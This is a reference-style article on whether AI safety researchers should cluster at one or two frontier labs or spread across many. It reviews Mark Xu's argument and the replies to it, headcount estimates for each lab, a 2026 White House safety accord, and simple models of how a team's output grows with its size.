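# Should AI safety researchers gather at a few frontier labs or spread across many?

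## What is the choice between gathering and spreading safety researchers?

AI safety researchers work full time on preventing severe harm from artificial intelligence. A few hundred people do this for the most advanced AI systems, and many of those employed by AI companies work at Anthropic. People in the field disagree about whether that is good. The same researchers could work in large teams at one or two companies (concentration) or in smaller teams across all or most of the companies that build the strongest models (dispersion).

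Those companies are the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. The US government works from a similar list. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A December Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists SpaceX instead of xAI (Elon Musk runs both). Nvidia differs from the other companies because it mostly sells chips.

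According to the same story, each of the six is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. The pledge doesn't specify the team's size, and a company could perhaps meet it by renaming an existing group. But any company that wants experienced people will be recruiting from the same small group.

### What safety researchers do, and why they are scarce

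Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on safe AI development. They define safe AI development as developing systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". Misuse means a person using the system to cause harm, and an accident means the system causing harm that nobody intended. Much of the work on accidents is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

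Safety researchers' daily work looks a lot like other machine-learning research. Some train a small model with a deliberate hidden flaw, then check whether a proposed safety test can find it. Others look inside a model for the patterns of activity that go with a particular behaviour, which requires access to the model's internals and often to copies saved earlier in training. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, or build monitors that watch AI agents and flag suspicious actions. They also do plenty of ordinary office work, such as asking for computing time and persuading a product team that a new monitor won't slow everything down.

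Few people have both kinds of knowledge that AI safety research requires. A safety researcher needs the skills of a good machine-learning engineer, which labs already bid against each other for, and a detailed understanding of how advanced systems might go wrong, which can take years to acquire. Someone with both could usually earn just as much making models more capable. Newcomers learn largely from people already in the field, so the number of safety researchers can't grow very fast.

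### Exportable research and in-house work

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can do good in two ways. Suppose she invents a method for detecting when a model is lying. If she publishes it, she is doing exportable research, because every other lab, as well as universities and governments, can use it. If she uses the method to find a problem in her own lab's next model and persuades her managers to delay the release, she is doing in-house work, and most of the benefit is limited to that lab's models. Many jobs include both kinds of work.

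The best lab for exportable research may be a poor choice for in-house work. For exportable research, a researcher should go wherever she'll do her best work, provided the employer allows publication. She needs strong colleagues, plenty of computing power and good models to experiment on, which tends to favour joining a big team. For in-house work, she should ask which lab would otherwise leave the job undone. She could add a lot at a lab where nobody else would insist on testing a model for deception, but little where dozens of people already would.

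The two also depend on each other, because someone at the receiving lab has to implement an exported method. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a careless developer with about ten worried employees, and wants researchers elsewhere to plan exportable work that such a group could apply. The methods would have to be cheap, use very little computing power and create almost no extra work for colleagues. Even a freely published method can fail to meet these requirements.

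A lab may find it harder to spread safety standards by example than to spread a technique. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) describes an open letter that Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote to former colleagues in December 2026. Anthropic hopes that other labs will follow its safety standards after seeing them in practice. Zarkesh argues that this may have little effect on rivals unless the companies trust each other and cooperate. His argument applies more to a lab's claim that its own caution will lead others to follow than to published research, because an engineer at a rival lab can rerun an experiment without trusting whoever ran it first.

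### The marginal researcher

Whichever kind of work a safety researcher chooses, the useful comparison is between what one more person would add in each place, given who is already there. Economists call this thinking at the margin, and the marginal researcher is that one additional person.

Suppose one lab has a safety team of four and another has a team of a hundred. The four spend all their time on the most urgent jobs, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities and answering questions that come up before a release. They have no time to build a monitor for the company's AI agents, so a fifth member would build one. At the large lab, several people already maintain such a monitor. A 101st member might make it slightly more accurate or start a more speculative project.

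Some invented numbers show why averages mislead here. Write V(n) for the total good that a team of n people does, in whatever unit you like:

- At the large lab, V(100) = 300 and V(101) = 301.
- At the small lab, V(4) = 4 and V(5) = 6.

The newcomer does twice as much good at the small lab, where she adds 2 units, as at the large lab, where she adds 1. The large lab still looks better to anyone comparing averages, because its team does 3 units of good per head and the small team does 1.

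Different numbers would reverse the answer. If good colleagues and ample computing power let the hundred-and-first person produce research that every lab then uses, she might add 5 units instead of 1, making the large lab clearly the better choice. The example also assumes that even a very small team gets something done. There may be a critical mass, a team size below which a group achieves little and above which each member achieves more. In that case, sending one person to the small lab could be a waste while sending ten together would be well worth it, and estimating the effect of one person at a time would not reveal this.

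The choice here is only how to divide a fixed number of safety researchers among a fixed number of frontier labs. Whether the world should have fewer AI companies or train many more safety researchers are separate questions, and possibly bigger ones. Fixing the totals also means that we have to count losses at other labs. If our researcher turns down the large lab and the large lab hires somebody from a third lab instead, the third lab is now short a researcher, and we have to include that loss.

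### Mark Xu's argument

The best-known case against the present arrangement is *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a short forum note by the alignment researcher Mark Xu. Xu compares Anthropic with Google DeepMind and thinks too many safety researchers choose Anthropic. The note dates from around the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that commenters mention in the replies.

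The argument is partly about who will build the most powerful systems. Google DeepMind has a lot of talent and Google owns its computers, so it could plausibly end up with the smartest models. Safety researchers should want a flourishing safety department wherever that happens. Anthropic rented its computing power, and Xu worried that a supplier such as Amazon might one day start a competing AI effort and stop renting out most of its computing power.

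Xu writes that Anthropic has a stronger safety culture than Google DeepMind, which makes it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work. If researchers choose jobs for comfort, they will tend to join Anthropic whether or not they do the most good there. Xu had also heard that many join without considering Google DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence of this. Google DeepMind had recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people no longer needed to choose Anthropic for its location.

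This is a good argument about the direction of a bias, but it is little help in estimating the size. A pull towards Anthropic could leave too many people there, or it could offset some other pull (perhaps Google's size and job security) and leave the numbers about right. Comfort is also hard to separate from productivity. Xu concedes that safety researchers at Google DeepMind face more politics and bureaucracy and might therefore get less done. Some hearsay supports this. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a comparison of the labs' published work, mentions DeepMind safety researchers who seem to find resources harder to get.

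Xu replies that lower productivity matters most if a researcher's impact comes mainly through the research itself, which Xu considers "possible but not that plausible". But someone who thinks safety researchers matter mainly for their findings can accept nearly everything else in the note and still conclude that the next recruit should go to Anthropic.

Some of the premises are out of date. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion and says it is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. A company of that size probably has more ways to secure computing power than the one Xu had in mind. The effect on the culture argument is less clear. Losing allies needn't make daily work at Anthropic less pleasant, but Anthropic would also hope to recruit those allies, and if they come to like the company less, its pull on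 researchers, which worried Xu, should weaken.

### The replies

Several people who answered Xu defended concentration. One suggested that gathering strong researchers in one place has compounding returns, because they work together, learn from each other and give each other feedback. The same person guessed that Anthropic gives its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher. They added that even if influence matters more than research, Anthropic might be far easier to influence than Google DeepMind, which is much larger and more bureaucratic.

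A commenter named Ray, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of both labs, went further. Ray thought that Anthropic's safety culture still wasn't good enough but that it might become "the one actually good scaling lab" (meaning frontier lab), while DeepMind was too far gone to fix. Ray admitted that it was hard to explain why having one good lab would help the world. This is a gap in the argument, since one careful lab doesn't directly change the models its rivals build.

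Another commenter objected that alignment research is valuable wherever it happens, as long as it is published. Ray partly agreed, saying that research at DeepMind might be fine, but that Xu had been asking where a person should go to have good second-order effects, such as changing how a company makes decisions. They weren't really disagreeing, because the commenter meant research that people elsewhere can use and Ray meant work inside a company. Much of the wider argument about where safety researchers should go also confuses the two.

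Other replies backed Xu. Two came from people recruiting for DeepMind's safety teams, who had an obvious interest in this view, though it may still be right. One of them thought it important that every lab have a good safety team. Another commenter thought that most people overrate Anthropic's lead on safety, and pointed to DeepMind's thinking about international coordination, but noted that Google has the final say over DeepMind.

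One respondent asked whether safety at a lab is an O-ring process, which fails if any one part fails, or a Swiss-cheese process, which fails only if every layer of defence does. The case for spreading people out depends heavily on the answer. Another concern is groupthink, which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, counts among the possible downsides of having so much of the field's talent at one company.

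### Inside or outside the labs

Xu thought that choosing between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably mattered less than choosing whether to work at a frontier lab at all. The alternatives include government bodies, such as the British and American AI safety institutes, and nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research. Xu worried in particular that if AI causes a disaster short of human extinction, or the public turns against AI companies, people may come to see lab employees as "corrupted", much as some climate activists might see a person who joined an oil company to cut its emissions. Xu didn't personally see safety staff at either lab that way.

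A commenter asked for evidence and offered three counterexamples. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a nonprofit and then became head of AI safety at the US institute. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK institute, and Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, founded METR. These careers show that a few years at a lab did no obvious harm to their reputations at the time. They don't test Xu's point, which was about how people would view such jobs after a disaster, because no disaster had happened.

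A more radical view is that frontier labs should have no safety researchers at all. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that such work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help a company turn them into products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Other engineers also keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, faster than anyone could invent general ways to contain them. Anyone who accepts this argument has no reason to care how researchers divide themselves among the labs. Others still have reason to look at what a particular job involves, because a researcher whose methods mostly improve the product may be adding less safety than the job title suggests, whatever the size of the team.

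## Where do AI safety researchers work now?

Published estimates of how many safety researchers each frontier lab employs vary widely. For OpenAI, one estimate is 15 and another is about 200. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "safety researcher".

### A survey of technical researchers

The most detailed count is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety worldwide and another 500 do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

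The technical total covers 67 active organisations, most of which aren't AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is the largest with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, METR (the nonprofit Beth Barnes founded) has 31 and Google DeepMind has 30. OpenAI has 15, about half as many as Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models. Meta has 5.

Together the four labs have 90 technical safety researchers, or 15% of the world total. The rest work at universities, nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes. If these figures are right, the choice between gathering and spreading lab researchers concerns fewer than a hundred people, and a few moves would matter a lot. If ten people left Anthropic for Meta, Meta's team would triple and Anthropic's would shrink by a quarter.

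McAleese estimated these numbers by looking at each organisation's team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work, and then making "an intuitive guess". For the labs, McAleese tried to include every team that works full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

This method picks up published research more easily than in-house work. Someone who spends the year testing unreleased models may leave no public trace, so a lab that publishes freely will look bigger than a secretive lab with the same number of safety staff.

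### Are the lab figures too low?

Several readers thought the survey's figures were too low. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese agreed that the figures might be too low, since both labs had grown quickly, and added that a lab could also have many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

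Another reader suggested that the true number of technical researchers could be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people had been doing technical safety research in 2016, but the 2025 version of the survey puts the number for that year at more than 100. Each new version may add people who were already in the field but had been overlooked. If so, the latest version must be missing people too.

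The argument is weaker than it looks, because McAleese also changed the method. In the 2022 version, McAleese assumed that an organisation starts with one safety researcher and grows steadily to its present size. The 2025 version treats each organisation as always having had its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. McAleese accepts that this makes the early figures too high, but this error is not evidence that the present figures leave anyone out.

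Still, McAleese said that the new version covers more organisations, and some of those presumably existed in 2022. Some undercounting is therefore likely, though nobody knows how much. There is also some overcounting, at least on the non-technical list. That list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing the most powerful AI systems.

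### A broader count of safety staff

In the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at AI companies and concluded that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

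Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both figures come from Olson's count, which the summary doesn't make entirely clear, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. OpenAI would then have the largest safety staff of the four, with more people than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

| Lab | Technical researchers, 2025 survey | Governance staff, 2025 survey | All safety staff, March 2026 count |
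|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no entry | about 170 with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | about 170 with Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200 |
| Meta | 5 | no entry | outside the count |
| xAI | no entry | no entry | 2 or 3 |

OpenAI goes from third place to first, and its number rises thirteenfold. OpenAI was growing fast, so hiring could explain some of the increase, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. Mentat points out that nobody has said what counts as a safety role in Olson's figure. It could include alignment researchers, red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses), policy staff, and trust-and-safety staff (who stop customers from abusing a product). A company with as many users as OpenAI needs many trust-and-safety staff, and McAleese would have left out nearly all of them.

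A small change in who counts as a safety researcher can change the ranking. Counting the governance staff in McAleese's survey along with the technical researchers puts Google DeepMind level with Anthropic, at 40 each. The tie means little, because Anthropic also has policy staff, whom the survey doesn't list.

The narrower count is the better guide to where alignment researchers are, because someone experienced in removing spam accounts can't easily take over research on whether a model has hidden objectives. The broader count may be more useful for in-house safety work in general, since much of that work is testing models and monitoring how people use them. But Olson's figure has no stated definition and doesn't include separate numbers for two of the four labs, so it can't support a precise ranking. At most, it casts doubt on the common assumption that Anthropic has the most safety staff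 of every kind.

The 3.4% average also obscures the biggest difference, which is between xAI and every other lab. With only two or three people working on safety, xAI can't staff a rota, let alone run a research programme. An average across labs is poor evidence of whether anyone checked a given model.

Safety staff may become a smaller share of the labs' workforce even if their number rises, because the labs are hiring so many other people. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that in early March 2026, sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research of all kinds made up only 12% and 7%.

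Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge that job postings are a poor substitute for a headcount. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 vacancies could be a large group that is growing or a new one with no members yet. But postings do show the direction of hiring, and both companies were mostly looking for people to sell and install their products.

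### Does Anthropic have half the field?

A participant in an online forum discussion about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism gave a much higher estimate of the company's share. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many safety researchers have come from it. The participant claimed that more than half of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people worked at Anthropic. When challenged, the participant cited spreadsheets made over several years and discussed with other people, and gave a current guess of about 55%.

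In McAleese's survey, Anthropic has 40 of about 600 technical researchers, or just under 7%. McAleese tried to count everyone in technical safety, including academics with no link to effective altruism, and gave each person equal weight. The forum estimate covers one community and gives more weight to people its author considers more talented.

Weighting by talent is reasonable in principle. If one exceptional researcher achieves as much as five ordinary ones, a headcount doesn't fully show where the field's strength lies. But someone has to choose the weights, and the forum participant didn't publish any. People who know Anthropic's researchers well may also rate them more highly than equally good people they have never met. The challenger particularly doubted that the estimate would hold if non-technical staff were included.

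Weighting can't be the whole explanation, because the same participant said that Anthropic had substantially more than 50% on a plain list of organisations with full-time safety employees, although this was probably an overcount. To reach 55% of McAleese's total while every other organisation stayed the same size, Anthropic would need about 690 technical safety researchers instead of 40, nearly twice as many safety staff as Olson found at four labs combined. So the participant must have left out many of the organisations in McAleese's survey, used a far looser definition of safety work at Anthropic, or both.

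In McAleese's survey, Anthropic has 40 of the 90 safety researchers at frontier labs, or 44%. This is the most relevant share for the choice between labs, and it is large for one company. It would fall to 40% if Google DeepMind really had 40 people.

### How concentrated are the labs' researchers?

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. The same sum works for safety researchers. With McAleese's four lab figures, the shares are 40/90, 30/90, 15/90 and 5/90, and the index is:

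0.444² + 0.333² + 0.167² + 0.056² ≈ 0.34

The index would be 1 if a single lab employed everybody. With four labs, the lowest it can be is 0.25, when all four teams are the same size. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal teams that would produce the same index. Here that is 2.9, so the researchers are about as concentrated as if all 90 were split evenly among three labs. Two researchers picked at random would have about a one in three chance of working at the same lab.

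The researchers are moderately concentrated, with 78% of them at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. An even spread across five labs, including xAI, would put 18 people in each. Getting there from McAleese's figures would mean moving 34 people, 22 from Anthropic and 12 from Google DeepMind. More than half of the 34 would go to xAI, which has no entry in the survey.

If McAleese's figures are too low by the same proportion for every lab, the index doesn't change, because the shares stay the same. Uneven errors matter more, though raising Google DeepMind's figure from 30 to 40 barely changes the index. If Anthropic has 80 technical researchers and the other figures are right, the index rises to 0.45.

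Olson's count gives an index between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on how the 170 people divide between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That is higher than McAleese's figure, but in Olson's count OpenAI has the most people. In both counts, one or two labs employ most of the safety researchers, but the counts differ on which labs.

The index doesn't account for how dangerous each lab's systems are. If two labs have the same number of safety researchers, moving ten more to either one lowers the index by the same amount, even if one lab has weak models and the other is about to build the most dangerous system in the world. A lab with no safety researchers adds nothing to the index, since zero squared is zero, so such labs show up only in the figures for individual labs.

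### Labs that the counts leave out

McAleese's list includes no Chinese AI companies, although firms such as Alibaba train strong models. It does include a group of ten at Peking University and, among the non-technical organisations, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with five people. One reader suggested looking in Chinese research institutes for people the survey had missed, and pointed out that some researchers concentrate on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. A survey that starts from a list of known safety groups will tend to miss these researchers, especially if they publish in another language or belong to a different social circle, so an organisation's absence from the list doesn't show that it has no safety researchers.

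Headcounts may also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research, because a safety researcher who directs a hundred AI agents may get more done than a colleague elsewhere with none. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that labs disclose three measurements, which are how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. It doesn't include the number of safety staff. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

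### Who could staff the new safety teams?

The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. Each company must announce a plan for technical safety controls by the same date. By the end of January, it must set minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

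Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can meet the staffing promise with people they already have. Meta had five technical safety researchers in McAleese's survey. SpaceX, which took xAI's place on the December list of companies, would start with xAI's two or three researchers. Nvidia is not in the survey.

Suppose Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia each wanted a team of ten experienced technical safety researchers. Together, they would need to find about 22 more people. McAleese estimates that the technical field grows by 21% a year, which is about 125 people, or ten a month. The companies agreed on the deadline less than four weeks before it falls. Even if every newcomer to the field joined one of these three companies, there wouldn't be enough of them in time, and most would be beginners who need someone to learn from.

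Experienced recruits would have to leave other jobs. If all 22 came from Anthropic, its technical safety team would shrink by more than half. If they came from METR, it would lose about 70% of its staff, just as six companies were looking for outside auditors. McAleese classes only three organisations as evaluators, which test what models can do and how they behave: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Together they have 100 people, half of them at the AI Security Institute and 19 at Apollo. One auditor could serve several companies, but each evaluator who joins a company's internal team is one fewer available to audit that company from outside.

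It would be easier for the companies to transfer their own security engineers. Faisal reports that by the end of the year they must also announce a process for checking that models don't access computer systems in unintended ways, along with plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. Security engineers and biologists can do much of this work, including people who wouldn't be counted as AI safety researchers. They would be less prepared to judge whether a model that passes its tests is hiding misalignment, so a company would still want at least a few people from the existing field.

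If Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia each built a team of ten without taking anyone from the other labs, the concentration index would fall from 0.34 to 0.23, a large change for a couple of dozen hires.

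## When does spreading researchers out beat gathering them together?

Whether the next safety researcher should join a big team or a small one depends largely on how a team's output changes as it grows. A small model, created for this reference with invented numbers, illustrates this.

Suppose we divide 120 safety researchers among three frontier labs, sending nᵢ of them to lab i. The weight wᵢ is the chance that lab i's systems turn out to matter most, perhaps because it is the first lab to build an AI that could do catastrophic damage. The three weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

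For now, all the work is in-house, so a researcher at one lab does nothing for the models at the other two. A team of n people does f(n) units of good if its lab turns out to be the one that matters, and none otherwise. The expected value of a split is:

V = w₁f(n₁) + w₂f(n₂) + w₃f(n₃)

### If each new member adds less than the last

If a team of n researchers does f(n) = √n units of good, a team of 16 does 4 units and a team of 64 does 8, so a team has to quadruple to double its output.

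- The best split is about 56, 43 and 22 people (rounding adds one person), with a value of 6.43.
- An equal split, with 40 people at each lab, has a value of 6.32.
- Sending everyone to the first lab has a value of 4.38.

The best split makes each team's size proportional to the square of its lab's weight. The last person at each lab then adds the same amount, about 0.027, so nobody could do more good by moving. If everyone is at the first lab, the 120th person adds only about 0.018. The first person to move to the third lab would add 0.25, nearly 14 times as much, even though that lab is the least likely to matter.

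Someone who doesn't know which of these three labs is ahead could spread researchers evenly and do less than 2% worse than the best split.

### How quickly do returns diminish?

The square root is an educated guess. Economists who study research use the term "stepping on toes" for the way people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent, λ, that is above 0 and at most 1. Doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower. Using a square root means setting λ to 0.5.

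Other models of AI progress use values above and below that. *GATE* (2025) cites an estimate of about 0.4 for human work on the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes 0.6, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from earlier work in economics. Using each of these as the exponent in f changes the best split, but an equal split stays close to the best.

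| Exponent in f | Best split of 120 people | Equal split, as a share of the best value | Everyone at the first lab, as a share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 53, 43, 24 | 99% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 56, 43, 22 | 98% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 59, 42, 18 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69, 40, 11 | 96% | 87% |
| 1 | 120, 0, 0 | 83% | 100% |

Putting everyone at the first lab beats an equal split only if the exponent is above about 0.83, and all three published values are lower. At exactly 1, the hundredth team member adds as much as the first, and everyone should go to the first lab because it is the most likely to matter. So concentration could be better even if big teams had no special advantage, as long as returns diminished slowly enough.

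The evidence for these exponents is poor. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for theirs. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier estimates because the results varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. Estimating an exponent also requires deciding whose work to count. Leaving out contributors in neighbouring fields makes the research effort look too small, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and including too many people makes it look too large.

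A bigger problem is that the exponents describe how fast a whole field makes discoveries, not how much good a team does inside one company. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the difference matters. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough for everybody, whereas a second factory that copies the first doubles the supply of goods.

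In-house safety work is more like the factory. If two labs each build a monitor for their own AI agents, neither effort is wasted, because each monitor protects different models. But with published research, moving people to separate labs doesn't stop them from duplicating each other's work, and may make duplication worse if they can't see one another's unfinished work. The exponents are therefore only a rough analogy for crowding inside one lab's safety team.

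A theoretical argument also supports a curve that flattens faster. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many unrelated problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, where the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If people solve the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort produces about the same benefit as the last, so returns are logarithmic. In the three-lab model, using f(n) = log(1 + n), so that an empty team produces zero, makes the best split 48, 42 and 30, roughly proportional to the weights themselves. Sending everyone to the first lab produces only about half as much value as that split.

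Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and it doesn't apply where one discovery is far bigger than all the others. Safety work at a lab with two or three safety staff is arguably still near the beginning, so the rule is least reliable for the small teams that spreading researchers out would create.

The curve could also go flat. Trammell argues that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones and people need time to coordinate. If no lab could use more than 40 safety researchers, an equal split would be best in the three-lab model. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than this kind of limit has, so a limit of 40 seems unlikely. A lab whose researchers each direct hundreds of AI agents might reach its limit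 much sooner, although better ways of coordinating agents would raise that limit.

### If small teams achieve nothing

Now suppose a safety team of fewer than 50 people achieves nothing, and a team of 50 or more achieves everything possible. The smaller team might spend all its time answering emails and never persuade management. Then f(n) is 0 when n is below 50 and 1 when n is 50 or more.

The equal split goes from nearly the best arrangement to the worst. With 40 people at each lab, no team is big enough and the value is 0. Putting everyone at the first lab has a value of 0.40. The best plan is to staff the first two labs, with 60 people each, for a value of 0.75. (Fifty at each would do, and the other 20 could stay at home.)

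The best split depends heavily on the size of the critical mass. If it were 40 or fewer, all three labs could have a working team, and the equal split would have the highest possible value, 1. If it were between 41 and 60, two labs could have one. Above 60, there would be enough people for only one team, so full concentration would be best. Critical mass is therefore an argument for concentration only when it is large compared with the number of researchers available. A critical mass of ten would be an argument for spreading people across many labs in groups of ten.

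A sharp cut-off is unrealistic, since the fiftieth person can hardly turn a useless team into a perfect one. A smoother curve is f(n) = n²/(n² + 2,500), where a team of 50 does half as much good as a team possibly could and a team of ten does about 4%. Putting about 60 people at each of two labs still has the highest value, 0.44, but the equal split (0.39) now beats putting everyone at the first lab (0.34).

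Thresholds also make it hard to find the best arrangement one move at a time. Suppose each lab has 40 people and there is a sharp threshold of 50. If people move one by one from the third lab to the first, the first nine moves improve nothing and only the tenth helps. Each of those nine people could correctly conclude that moving alone would be pointless. A group that agreed to move together would do better than the same people deciding separately.

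### If the labs are less alike

The three weights are fairly close together, which makes the equal split look better than it would if they were further apart. If the first lab had a weight of 0.80 and the others had 0.10 each, the best allocation under the square-root curve would place about 116 of the 120 people at the first lab. In general, with the square root and three labs, sending everyone to one lab beats an equal split if that lab has more than a 58% chance of mattering most. Someone who is very confident about which company will win therefore has a good reason to favour concentration, even if big teams are no better than small ones.

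Equal splits can do badly when the recipients are very different. *Theoretical research without projects* (2018) describes a similar model for dividing research money among six scientists, each with their own curve relating money to output. In one example, equal shares produced only about 67% of the best possible total. The best division also changed with the amount of money available. In the three-lab model, the curve determines whether the best division changes with the number of researchers. With the square root, each lab's best share stays the same. With a threshold of 50, 120 researchers should go to two labs, but 150 would be enough to staff all three. If real labs have thresholds, or curves that differ from lab to lab, a split that is right for 120 researchers could be wrong for 240.

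Labs may also differ in how much a researcher can get done. If the good done at a lab grows with the square root of its number of researchers, a lab where the same number of researchers would do half as much good should have a quarter as many as an otherwise identical lab. Mark Xu's case for Google DeepMind therefore depends on how much its bureaucracy slows researchers down, which Xu leaves open.

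The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the beliefs that would justify an actual split. McAleese's figures are 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. If those were the only labs that mattered, people were equally productive everywhere and the square root were right, this split would be best for someone who gave Anthropic a 35% chance of mattering most, Google DeepMind 31%, OpenAI 22% and Meta 12%.

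Those beliefs are plausible. Someone who thought Google DeepMind and Anthropic were equally likely to matter most could still accept a ratio of 40 to 30 if researchers got about 13% less done at Google DeepMind. It is much harder to justify having almost nobody at a lab with a real chance of building the most dangerous system, unless a small team there would be useless.

### Adding research that every lab can use

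So far, the model has left out publication. When labs can share research, a discovery at one can help all three, but the receiving labs still need people who can put the method to use. Sharing therefore removes less of the reason to spread researchers out than it might seem. An organisation's ability to use outside research is called its absorptive capacity.

Suppose that a lab with at least ten safety researchers can use every published finding, and that a smaller lab can use a tenth of the findings for each researcher it has. Suppose also that each researcher produces more in a larger team, an agglomeration effect. A team of n people produces n^1.2 units of findings, so doubling a team multiplies its output by about 2.3. The score for an arrangement is the total findings from all teams multiplied by the total weight of the labs that can use them.

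| People at each lab | In-house value, square root | In-house value, threshold of 50 | Exportable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 0, 0 | 4.38 | 0.40 | 125 |
| 60, 60, 0 | 5.81 | 0.75 | 204 |
| 100, 10, 10 | 5.90 | 0.40 | 283 |
| 56, 43, 22 | 6.43 | 0.40 | 255 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 6.32 | 0 | 251 |

(The three value columns have different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Putting everyone at the first lab produces the most discoveries, but leaves a 60% chance that the lab that matters has nobody to apply them. For exportable research, the best of these arrangements is one large team with a small outpost at each of the other labs, which produces about 13% more than an equal split. For in-house research under the square root, the same arrangement falls only about 8% short of the best value. Under these assumptions, one lab should have a big team, but every other lab should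 have its first ten people before the biggest adds its hundred-and-first.

This arrangement depends on the big lab publishing its work. If it kept half of its findings to itself while the other two labs published everything, the exportable value would fall from 283 to about 208, well below that of an equal split with full publication. The arrangement also depends on ten people being enough for a lab to make use of outside research. If a lab needed 50, the two outposts would absorb only a fifth of that research, and two teams of 60 would be better.

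### Weak links and layers of defence

Researchers aren't interchangeable, though all of these calculations treat them as if they were. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that even a huge number of mediocre researchers couldn't replace one genius. If so, it matters which people work together as well as how many there are.

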